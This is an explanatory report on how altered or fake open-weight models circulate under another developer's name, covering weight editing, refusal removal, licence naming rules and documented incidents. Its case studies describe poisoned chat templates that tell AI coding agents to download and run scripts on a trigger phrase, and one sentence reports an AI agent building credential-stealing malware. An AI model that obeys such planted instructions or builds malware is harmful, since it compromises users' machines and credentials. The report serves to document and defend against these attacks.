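# Protecting the identity of a released AI model against misattributed fine-tuned derivatives

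## What is a released model's identity, and how can a derivative misuse it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Anyone can also modify the weights and share the result, and nothing technical forces them to change the model's name. A model with one developer's name may therefore give advice that the developer trained its own model to withhold. This is sometimes fraud and sometimes just careless labeling. Whether someone has misused the name depends on what it referred to, and people use model names to refer to at least four different things.

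### What weights are, and how people change them

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They are set during training and hold what the model has learned, as the Centre for Future Generations report *Beyond the binary* explains. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They define a model as the trained parameters and the architecture (the plan of the layers), and a system as a model plus everything around it, including the user interface.

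Heron-8B is an invented model with eight billion weights, which its developer has trained to be cautious with medical questions and to decline requests for help with weapons. At two bytes per weight, it is a 16-gigabyte download. Once the file is public, the developer cannot take it back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When an April 2025 update of GPT-4o was too sycophantic, OpenAI reverted to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

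A derivative is a model that someone makes by changing the weights of another, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. A popular cheap method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a layer's original matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction to it, so that the layer computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. The method saves money because these matrices are thin, as Cheung, Dantam and colleagues explain in *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026). In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 131,072 at rank 16, less than one per cent as many. The derivative's maker can distribute the correction as a small separate file, called an adapter, or add it permanently to W, which leaves a file of the same size and layout as the original.

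Direct editing changes weights by calculation, without new training. An editor can subtract the original's weights from those of a fine-tuned version, treat the difference as a portable bundle of learned behaviour, and then add it to another model of the same shape, or subtract it to suppress the behaviour. Merging blends whole models by the same arithmetic. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a tool for tracing the ancestry of models, give a general form:

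W = B + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B)

Here B is the shared base, each Wᵢ is a fine-tuned version of it, and λᵢ sets how much of that version goes into the merged model. A merged model has several parents, which sometimes behave quite differently.

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision, for example at four bits each instead of sixteen, so that the model fits on a laptop. Bin Adil and Aamir tested a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The file was 4.4 gigabytes, compared with roughly 15 for a model of that size at full precision. On their measure of similarity, 1 means that two sets of sampled weights point in the same direction and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

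All of these are derivatives because they inherit the released model's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gave its annotators the same rule for sorting models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site from which people download models by name), so a model that only shares another's architecture or code does not count as derived. The rule also excludes a model trained from scratch on Heron-8B's answers, a practice called distillation, even if it comes to sound like Heron. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) classes such a model as independent of its teacher because its weights began from a different random initialisation.

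### Four things called Heron-8B

In the strictest sense, "Heron-8B" means the exact set of numbers that the developer posted. Anyone with both files can check whether they match byte for byte, but this definition is stricter than most users need. Zhu and colleagues describe a way to change the file without changing the model's behavior. Shuffling the hidden units within a layer reorders the rows of the matrices that feed them and the columns of the matrix that follows. This moves thousands of numbers, but the model still gives the same output for every input.

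A name can also cover a family of models. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found a base model's name in 39.8% of the model names it examined and a size in 34.3%. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced one family, 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1, across five generations. Uploaders disagree about when a model needs a new name. According to *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), most name a model after its architecture, but Meta gave NLLB its own name because it had a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces.

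A model also has a character. Regular users come to think of Heron as the careful one, which asks about symptoms before it offers advice and will not discuss weapons. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, a philosophical paper on how people recognise Anthropic's model Claude, distinguishes such a character from whatever displays it. A human parodist or another model can imitate Claude's writing, and Claude itself can follow an instruction to write quite differently. Loi compares this to the style of the guitarist David Gilmour, which an experienced listener can recognise in an unfamiliar solo and a skilled copyist can reproduce. Loi concedes that it is untested whether people could still recognise a model's character without the branding and pet phrases. The distinction holds either way, because a model can change character or share one with another model.

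Last, a model's name is a brand, and a brand conveys fairly little to a buyer. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*, a 2003 case about a relabelled war documentary, the US Supreme Court observed that someone who buys a branded cola believes that the company produced the drink, or at least stands behind it, but does not necessarily believe that the company invented the formula. For a model, standing behind it would mean that a known organisation ran the safety tests, wrote the documentation and can be held responsible for both.

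Once someone modifies the weights, the model may fit one of these meanings and not the others. If someone changes Heron-8B so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, the result belongs to the Heron family but lacks Heron's character and its developer's backing. A distilled imitation might have the character without belonging to the family. A seller can therefore call a derivative "Heron", which is true of its descent, and let customers take the name as a claim about character or backing.

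### Copy, altered derivative or unrelated model

Any test of a suspect model has to place it in one of three categories: an exact copy or faithful conversion of the original, an altered derivative, or an unrelated model. A faithful conversion is a copy in another format or precision that is meant to behave like the original. An altered derivative has values or refusals that differ from the original's. Cheung and colleagues, who study image generators, similarly divide all models into the base model, its adaptations, and everything else, so that every model belongs to exactly one category.

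They also point out that an investigator may need only one of two distinctions in this scheme. Refuting a host who claims to serve the untouched original requires separating the original from all other models, whether or not they are related to it. Refuting a company that claims to have built its model independently requires separating the original and its descendants from unrelated models. A lineage test, which checks whether one model descends from another, makes only the second distinction, so a positive result is no evidence that the suspect still behaves like its ancestor.

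The difficult boundary to draw is between a faithful conversion of a model and an altered derivative. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They propose measuring the change in behaviour, either directly, by comparing capabilities and individual answers, or through proxies such as the computation and data used to make the change. They leave the threshold to policymakers.

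Such proxies suit some purposes, but they don't reliably show whether a derivative still behaves like the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, under EU guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Changing a model's values takes far less. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that even safeguards built to resist tampering can be undone in a few minutes with dozens of training examples. Weight similarity is also a poor guide. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model typically score 0.99 or more against each other on measures like the one Bin Adil and Aamir use, and their harmless four-bit copy scored about the same against its parent. A compressed Heron that still refuses to discuss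 weapons and a full-size Heron that no longer refuses could have weights equally close to the original's, despite behaving differently.

### Passing off and concealed origin

American trademark law distinguishes two ways of misstating where a product comes from, and the *Dastar* opinion defines both in a footnote. Passing off is presenting one's own goods as someone else's, as Coca-Cola would if it sold its drink as Pepsi. Reverse passing off is presenting someone else's goods as one's own, as Coca-Cola would if it sold Pepsi as Coke. Applied to models, passing off means presenting a derivative or an unrelated model as the original. Reverse passing off, here called concealed origin, means presenting a derivative as its maker's own work. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the example of Llama3-V, a 2024 project whose makers had substantially copied another group's model.

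Suppose an altered Heron tells a user to stop taking heart medication. If the service calls itself Heron-8B, the user will blame Heron's developer, as will any journalist or regulator who relies on the label. If the host has renamed the model "Osprey", the complaint goes to the makers of Osprey. Heron's developer loses credit, and perhaps licence fees, but nobody blames it for the advice until someone traces Osprey back to Heron. Only the first case, passing off, puts another party's conduct under the original's name. Cheung and colleagues likewise treat concealed origin as a matter of intellectual property and passing off as one of accountability, since harmful output from a model passed off as the original can damage the original developer's reputation or lead to legal action against it.

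The same host may benefit from claiming that its model is proprietary when a licence restricts derivatives, or from claiming that the public original behaves the same way when the model has produced something illegal. Someone can also pass off a derivative without intending to deceive, for example by copying a page title without thinking.

### Where the label can fail

A hobbyist fine-tunes Heron-8B on posts from a medical forum and uploads the result to Hugging Face under the original name, with a copy of the developer's model card, the document that states a model's origin, uses, tests and limits. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes a field where the uploader can name the base model, and the hub then infers whether the upload is an adapter, merge, quantized version or finetune. The field is optional, as Bin Adil and Aamir note, and nobody verifies it. The hobbyist leaves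 it blank, and the copied card reports safety results for the original weights rather than the fine-tuned ones. This mismatch may matter even though the hobbyist meant well, because fine-tuning on benign data can also bring out harmful behaviour, as Casper and colleagues report.

A second volunteer compresses the hobbyist's model by quantising it to four bits and posts it as "Heron-8B-Q4". Hugging Face suggests keeping quantised versions in a separate repository, linking them to their base model and documenting differences in performance. The volunteer creates a separate repository but skips the other two steps. Because the name indicates compression but not fine-tuning, anyone reading it would expect a faithful conversion of the developer's release. Many people who believe they use Heron will only ever encounter it in compressed form. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, GGUF, a format for compressed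 models that run on personal computers, accounts for a large share of downloads.

*The hosted endpoint.* A company offers "heron-8b" through an endpoint, a service that takes in text and returns the model's answer. Customers never see the model's files, and the company might be running the developer's weights, the volunteer's four-bit version or a different, cheaper model. Asking the model what it is provides little evidence, because models misreport their names.

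A clinic buys a triage assistant "powered by Heron-8B". The assistant may use the developer's exact weights and still behave differently from the developer's model, because the product's maker has added hidden instructions, reference documents and filters. The label would then be accurate about the weights but could badly mislead the clinic about the assistant's character. Sun and colleagues propose a definition under which these additions are part of the system, not the model. They describe a Chinese case in which this distinction mattered. The developers of AlienChat, a chat application, were convicted of producing obscene material, and the court placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the behaviour.

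### What identity integrity would require

A model has identity integrity when its name refers only to what its developer released and changed versions are labeled as changed. For Heron-8B, the hobbyist would have to choose a distinguishable name, identify the parent model and describe the fine-tuning. The volunteer would have to record which file they compressed, and the hosting company would have to record which weights it runs and at what precision. The maker of the triage assistant would have to separate claims about Heron from claims about what the maker added.

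The condition allows any change to the weights. A model with its refusals removed satisfies it if the title and card make the change plain. Osprey, which conceals its origin, breaks only the labelling half, since its makers never use Heron's name. Faithful conversions are harder to judge because almost any compression shifts some answers. Someone has to decide how far a copy may drift before it must be labelled as changed, and whether drift in refusals should count for more than drift in, for example, arithmetic.

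## What harm have altered or fake models done under another's name?

Criminals have repeatedly put the names of well-known models on malware, and researchers have shown that a model altered to give a false answer can circulate under a borrowed name. People have also altered thousands of models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, though most of the known ones advertise the change. None of the best-documented incidents involves all three parts of the harm that identity integrity guards against, which are a borrowed name, altered values and someone harmed by those values.

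Some of the evidence comes from demonstrations, in which researchers planted a fake to show it was possible, and some comes from real attacks on strangers. The rest, including most of the worst scenarios, is argument about what could happen.

### One false fact under a misspelled name

In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Mithril Security changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Mithril was building a product to certify where models come from. When a user asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin, but it answered much as before on other subjects. *PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the h.

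They also ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, and the scores differed by only 0.1 points. They concluded that a hub that screened uploads by benchmark would not have caught the altered model.

Benchmarks can miss a small change because they test only a sample of questions. If an altered model differs from the original on a fraction p of all the questions a tester might ask, a random sample of n questions has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of missing the change. If the change affects one question in 100,000, a test of 1,000 questions misses it 99% of the time, and a test of 2,000 misses it 98% of the time. ToxiGen was unlikely to include a question about the moon. Even if a test does include an affected question, one wrong answer in a thousand moves the average score by only a tenth of a percentage point, and legitimate compression of the model could easily change as many answers.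 Two models can also earn the same score by getting different questions wrong.

A matching benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a file is the original. Benchmarks detect broad changes much better. Removing a model's refusals changes its answers to a whole class of requests, so a few dozen well-chosen prompts will usually reveal the change.

As an attack, PoisonGPT achieved very little. People downloaded it just over 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Its page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI, but didn't mention the false fact. Huynh told Vice that the downloaders probably knew about the tampering and that hardly anyone would have left the h out of "EleutherAI" by accident. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the correctly spelled name. Hugging Face disabled the repository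 for breaking its rules on deceptive content. A spokeswoman fairly described Mithril's framing as an advertisement for its product, but agreed that current ways of examining models can miss important behaviour.

Huynh and Hardouin also imagined a government corrupting popular models to spread misinformation or plant weaknesses in generated code. Their experiment supports one step of that scenario, that a narrow change is hard to notice. It offers no evidence on the other steps, such as getting many people to adopt the corrupted model.

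### Abandoned names

PoisonGPT depended on a typing error, but Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* how to take over a name that users type correctly. Both work at Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Software usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by a two-part name, the account followed by the model. When an organisation deleted its account, Hugging Face made the account name available again. Anyone could then register it and upload a different file under the old model's name. Programs that still used the old two-part name would download the new file.

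Sometimes users would get no warning that a model had been replaced. Suppose a larger company buys the developer of Heron-8B, moves the model to its own account and deletes the developer's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so customers' software keeps working and they have no reason to update it. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a model called Heron-8B, those requests go to the stranger's model instead. Deleting the model without transferring it at least produces an error message until someone claims the name.

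Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two commercial platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each platform, they registered an abandoned account name, uploaded a model containing hidden code under that name, and deployed it. Both times, the code gave them remote access to the environment running the model. On Google's platform, that environment was a container with limited access. They also found thousands of open-source projects whose code requested models under account names that a stranger could claim.

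Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. The researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no specific fix by either company. When they published in September 2025, they considered the risk unresolved. Users can protect themselves by requesting a fixed version of a model instead of whatever is currently published under its name.

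This was also a demonstration. The test models carried code for remotely accessing and controlling machines, and did not give anyone altered advice. In the article's hypothetical medical example, an attacker revives the account of a defunct dental company, and clinics that rely on its cavity detector begin to get wrong diagnoses.

### Malware with a model's name on it

*I see models being a whole other thing*, first posted in 2023, had no examples of look-alike-name attacks on Hugging Face to cite, but there have been several since.

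In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). By 7 May a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" was among the most prominent on Hugging Face. Its creators had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF, and had added an instruction to run a small program after downloading. On Windows, the program silently installed software that stole saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. The security company HiddenLayer discovered the theft and gives the details in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

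The fake reached first place in Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers are almost certainly inflated. Of the likes, 657 came from accounts with names in one of two machine-generated patterns, most of them a first name, a surname and three digits. The attackers probably made some of the downloads themselves to climb the ranking, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. HiddenLayer doesn't say how many computers were infected, and the number of victims can't be estimated from the downloads. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six related repositories, with names that included "DeepSeek-V4-Pro" and an "uncensored" version of Google's Gemma.

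The case shows that a copied model card and a plausible account name can get a fake to the top of the largest model hub. It provides little evidence about altered values, because the program ran a dummy model as a decoy and the thieves seemed to have no interest in what an AI would tell people.

A campaign that began in September 2026 imitated small test versions of Qwen2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, reports that the firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face with over 32,000 downloads in total. The most popular, "qwen2-tiny", had 28,412 downloads and contained a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's server instead of a model. The script ran only if users had allowed code from the repository to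 execute, a setting that some legitimate models need. Hugging Face's automatic scanners gave no warning.

There is some direct evidence of victims in this case. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet took in about $5,000, and its researchers watched nine machines, apparently in a single computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later. No one is known to have been harmed by the fake "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" that appeared on 24 November 2026, which contained credential-stealing code instead of weights. An AI agent had built it, and the code first stole credentials from the agent's own machine, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories in that campaign the same day.

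Honest derivatives often carry the parent model's name plus a suffix, so names like "qwen2-tiny" and "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which contain no spelling mistakes, look ordinary on a model hub. In other software registries, a small variation on a famous name is a warning sign. *I see models being a whole other thing* predicts that detectors built on that idea will miss attacks that exploit model naming conventions.

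One real attack changed what models said by using the chat template, a small program stored with a model that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In two of the five, the template gave the model a hidden instruction to open every answer with a line of code, which unpacked malware from the end of the model file if a user copied and ran it. In the other three, the template instructed AI coding agents to download and run a script when a trigger phrase appeared. The trigger was "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

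The most downloaded of the five was named "Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF". "Huihui" points to huihui-ai, a prolific producer of models edited to remove their tendency to refuse, which are usually called "abliterated". A stranger's repository therefore carried a known producer's label, and the model in it had instructions that the label did not disclose. This is close to a full case of an altered model doing harm under another's name, but the weights may have matched the name exactly, and the attacker wanted access to computers. Few people can have encountered the altered behaviour, because the attacker switched on the template in the two models with hidden malware on 26 November, one day before Düzgün recorded the download counts.

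The true rate of tampering may be higher than five in 3.27 million. Düzgün looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, and would have missed a model whose weights gave false medical advice. The rest of the record probably has the same bias, because security companies found most of these fakes, and they search for malicious code, which contacts servers, drops files and sets off alarms when it runs. A model trained to play down chest pain does none of this, so the absence of known attacks of this kind is only weak evidence that none has happened.

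### Altered models that advertise the change

Altered derivatives are easy to find. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) counted them for the company 10a Labs in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. They searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms in several languages and reviewed everything that 15 known producers had published. They identified 3,471 original models with refusals removed and 8,164 repackagings (compressed or converted copies that run on ordinary computers) from January 2024 to early March 2026. The figures are approximate because GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 candidates in a single pass without a human check, and because they counted repositories, so the same weights can appear many times.

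Until November 2025, people published about 89 original models a month with their refusals removed. Then a free tool called Heretic reduced the job to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338. Other counts differ because they use other search terms and dates. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story by the US broadcaster NPR on Michigan Public's site, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models in spring 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models with any of three common tags in July.

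*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), an earlier study, used a broader search that included "roleplay" and found 8,608 repositories as of September 2025. Together, they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million of one popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Downloads overstate the number of users, since a program that runs on a fresh cloud machine may download the same file again each time.

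Sokhansanj also tested whether the models behaved as labelled. He gave 50 prompts, most of them plain requests for something harmful or illegal, to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and it agreed with Sokhansanj's own judgement of compliance on 99.7% of a sample of 300. Most of the modified models did not have their own parent among the five, so the comparison is inexact. One of the unmodified models, a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, complied with 39% of requests. Still, the 60-point gap leaves little doubt that the modified models have different values from the originals.

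The label "uncensored" is still a rough description, because users can't tell from it which refusals have changed. Compliance with harmful instructions, such as those for phishing scripts, rose from almost nothing to over 75%, while compliance with requests that called for bias or stereotyping rose least.

Most known altered models advertise the change because it attracts users. People who want a model without refusals search for words like "uncensored", so producers put those words in the title. Triangle104, an account responsible for 936 of the repackagings, chose what to copy by searching for such terms. A model's name can combine this advertising with the original developer's brand. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned one called "Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition", built on a model from Mistral. The name correctly identifies the original developer, but someone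 new to the Dolphin series might also expect it to refuse the same requests as Mistral's model.

These counts can miss altered models that are not labelled as altered. If someone strips a model's refusals and uploads it under the original name with the original card, a keyword search for refusal-removed models will not find it. Sokhansanj acknowledges that his search may have missed models with other names. Garcia and colleagues' search through known producers would catch some unlabelled models, but only from people who already had a reputation for making labelled ones. The number of unlabelled altered derivatives is therefore unknown, and it cannot be estimated from the labelled ones, because someone who wants to hide a change has the opposite motive from someone who wants to promote it.

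Labels can also lose information without anyone hiding it. Sokhansanj tested "BlackSheep-24B" and "XortronCriminalComputingConfig", the most compliant of all the models tested. Neither name identifies a parent or uses a standard term for removed refusals. More information can be lost each time a model is repackaged. Garcia and colleagues could not determine the base model for 777 of their 12,360 entries. Most of the 777 were repackaged models with custom names and no record of a parent. Removing an upload does not correct the labels on its copies. Triangle104's account has since gone from Hugging Face, but copies of its files still circulate.

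### Values lost by accident

Many uploaders change a model's values without meaning to, so they don't advertise the change. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured such changes in public derivatives of two small models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. They scored each derivative and its original on 15 benchmarks covering resistance to harmful requests, misuse for hacking, needless refusals and general ability. The safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful attempts that succeed, averaged over five benchmarks. The table shows how many points some derivatives lost relative to their originals, with a minus sign marking a gain.

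| Derivative | Safety | Willingness to answer harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From Llama-3.2-1B** | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.2 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (function calling) | 5.7 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
| code-instruct (coding) | 3.1 | −12.6 | 12.4 |
| Abliterated (refusals removed) | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| **From Qwen3-1.7B** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder (coding) | 13.5 | 9.0 | 16.9 |
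| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (function calling) | −18.5 | 29.7 | 0.6 |

Among the Llama derivatives, one tuned for coding and one tuned for function calling, which lets a model operate other software, had larger drops in their safety scores than the one with its refusals deliberately removed. Of the three, only that one had an alarming name. The removal may have been ineffective, and the score also covers more than refusal, such as resistance to instructions hidden in a text.

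Safety rose in some models and fell in others. Qwen3-1.7B-FC became much safer by this measure, but it also refused harmless requests far more often, so its name would mislead a user who expected Qwen's usual helpfulness. On average, the Llama group lost 4.9 points of safety, while the Qwen group gained 0.7. The Llama average includes the base model that Meta later trained to follow instructions, which is an ancestor of the original, not a derivative. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points.

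Twelve models are too few to show how often ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's values, and Han and Takahashi did not choose them at random. They favoured well-documented models, which may make fine-tuning look safer than it is, and included some deliberately unsafe ones, which has the opposite effect. Still, their results show that a model's stated purpose is a poor guide to its safety. Neither the task descriptions and safety notes on the model cards nor an examination of the model's internals could replace testing. In Sushi-Coder, for example, the internal pattern most closely linked to refusal had barely changed from the original model's.

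The hobbyist's version of Heron-8B would pose the same problem even under an honest name such as "Heron-8B-medical". Nobody, including the hobbyist, would know whether it was still as cautious as the original.

### Who bears the harm

The best-documented losses are to users, through stolen computing power and malware built to take their passwords. A false name leads people to trust such software, and someone who would never run an unknown program may well run one that appears to come from OpenAI. Altered answers could also harm users who act on them. Huynh and Hardouin give the example of a school that unknowingly gives its pupils a history tutor with a false fact about the moon landing. No school is known to have done so, and a student might catch that error, but a change in how a model weighs symptoms would be much harder to spot.

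The original developer risks being blamed, but there is little evidence of this so far. In 2026, attackers put the names of models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta on fakes, and the coverage treated the companies as having been impersonated. But those fakes carried malware, which is plainly not part of a language model, so a developer can disown it quickly. A genuine model might also give bad advice, so a developer accused of it would have to show that the answer came from someone else's version, perhaps without access to that version's files.

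Researchers can end up measuring the wrong model. If a laboratory tests the volunteer's compressed copy of the hobbyist's model believing it is Heron-8B, it will publish the hobbyist's safety results under Heron's name. Studies of the whole field are also vulnerable because they rely on names. Sokhansanj assigned models to families partly by looking for words such as "Mistral" in their titles and tags, so a false name would be counted in the statistics. Inflated downloads like those of the fake Privacy Filter also distort popularity figures. Hosted services that substitute a different model without telling users cause similar errors.

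A model's output can harm people who never chose or saw the model. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend refusal-removed models, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious, built for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. NPR reports more anecdotal evidence, including a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. It also describes legitimate uses, such as security research and simulations of terrorist attacks for police training or planning. It is unclear how common any of these uses are, because the models run on people's own computers, where the developers cannot see what anyone asks.

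In nearly all these cases, the person running the model knew it was altered and wanted it that way. An accurate label would not have protected the victims of a scam, and it might have helped the scammer find the right tool. A false or missing label causes harm when the person choosing the model wants the original. The clinic with the triage assistant, for example, relies on Heron's caution to protect its patients. If the assistant runs the hobbyist's version instead, the clinic has no reason to check its advice more closely than before, and the patients cannot know that anything has changed.

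## What do licences require a derivative to be called?

A model's licence sets the conditions for copying, changing and sharing its weights, so it is a developer's first chance to control what other people call a changed version. Few developers use it to keep names accurate. Most open-weight licences have no rule about a derivative's name, and the best-known rule, in Meta's Llama licences, requires people to put the Llama name on models that Meta has never tested.

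### How "Llama" became a compulsory name

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) had no rule for naming derivatives. Anyone who passed on the model or a derivative had to include the licence, and copies of the model had to come with a one-line copyright notice in a text file. Meta also banned using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model.

Meta began to require visible credit with Llama 3, in April 2024. Products built on the model had to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", and any distributed model made using it needed a name beginning with "Llama 3". Meta rewrote the rule three months later for Llama 3.1, and Mitchell marks up the differences in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. The compulsory prefix became "Llama", the badge became "Built with Llama", and Meta dropped the ban on using Llama to improve other models, but the naming rule now also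 covered models trained on Llama's outputs. Mitchell guesses that Meta removed its own name from the branding to make Llama look more like a community project. Meta kept the new rule in the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025).

If someone removes the refusals from Llama 3.2 and publishes the result, the licence requires the new model's name to begin with "Llama" and a related web page or document to prominently display "Built with Llama". The name "Llama-3.2-Helper" would comply. The publisher doesn't have to add a word like "uncensored" or mention anywhere that the refusals were removed.

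Suppose a company designs its own architecture, starts from random weights and trains the model partly on text that Llama 3.1 wrote. The model contains no Llama weights, so a lineage test should find no relation, but its name must still begin with "Llama". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* covers this case and gives "Llama Xxxx" as a compliant name. The company can leave out the "Built with Llama" badge, because the model might not contain any Llama. The licence sets no minimum share of Llama text, so on a literal reading a few thousand answers in a very large training set would trigger the naming requirement.

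A name that begins with "Llama" may therefore belong to Meta's own release, an altered derivative or an unrelated model. All three publishers are following the licence, and a user who wants Meta's release has to identify it from the rest of the name.

The naming rule is useful beyond advertising because hiding a model's origin breaches the licence. If researchers discover a weakness in Llama's weights, people running a model called "Llama-something" have a reason to check theirs for it. But Meta has made the name less useful for this since Llama 3. The name no longer has to state the generation, and it now also appears on models that inherited no Llama weights.

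In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers from its own R1 model and called the result "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B". Unless Meta had agreed to it, that name breaks the rule that a derivative's name must begin with "Llama". But it is a better name than the rule would have produced, because someone who knows the jargon can tell from it who made the model, how they made it and what they started from.

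Not every developer could adopt Meta's rule. If Heron's developer also required its model's name to come first, nobody could lawfully release a model trained on answers from both Heron and Llama. Alibaba's licence for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 avoided this problem by letting people put "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation and name the model whatever they liked.

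Meta wrote its naming rule mainly to protect its brand. Licensees may use the word "Llama" only as far as the rule requires, they must follow Meta's brand guidelines, and any goodwill from the name belongs to Meta. Separately, licensees must cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over what they did with the model. An anonymous hobbyist is unlikely to be able to pay, and this requirement doesn't help a user who was misled by the name.

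### Licences that require a new name

Some software licences instead restrict the use of the original name. Under version 1.1 of the Apache licence, from 2000, nobody could put "Apache" in the name of a derived product without written permission. The licence of the programming language PHP has a similar rule. Under the SIL Open Font License, which many free fonts use, a designer can reserve a font's name, and anyone who changes the font, even just its file format, must call it something else.

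Advocates of free software object to most limits on modification, but they accept a requirement that changed versions be labelled as different from the original. Both the Open Source Definition and the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run operating system based on Linux, allow a licence to require a different name or version number for changed versions. People can still change the program under this requirement, but they can't present their version as the original.

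The best-known test of a renaming rule was a dispute between Debian and Mozilla over the web browser Firefox. Anyone may change and redistribute Firefox's code, but Mozilla, its developer, controls the name and the fox logo as trademarks. Debian shipped Firefox with its own patches. It left out the official logo because Mozilla's copyright terms did not let people modify it, and Debian includes only material that people can modify.

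In February 2006 Mike Connor of Mozilla wrote in Debian's bug tracker that Debian could not use the Firefox name without the logo. Mozilla also expected to approve the patches in any browser called Firefox. Debian supports each release for years and fixes security holes in the old version instead of moving users to a new one. Its developers thought Mozilla's terms unworkable because they would have had to wait for approval of each fix or risk losing the name while a release was still supported. They renamed the browser Iceweasel, which shipped in Debian 4.0 in April 2007. Debian went back to "Firefox" in 2016, after Mozilla accepted that Debian's patches did not harm the browser's quality. The terms for the logo had also changed by then.

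The renaming suited both organisations. Debian could patch the browser without asking, and Mozilla was not held responsible for patches it had not approved. But users had to learn that Iceweasel was Firefox with small changes, and some websites did not recognise the browser.

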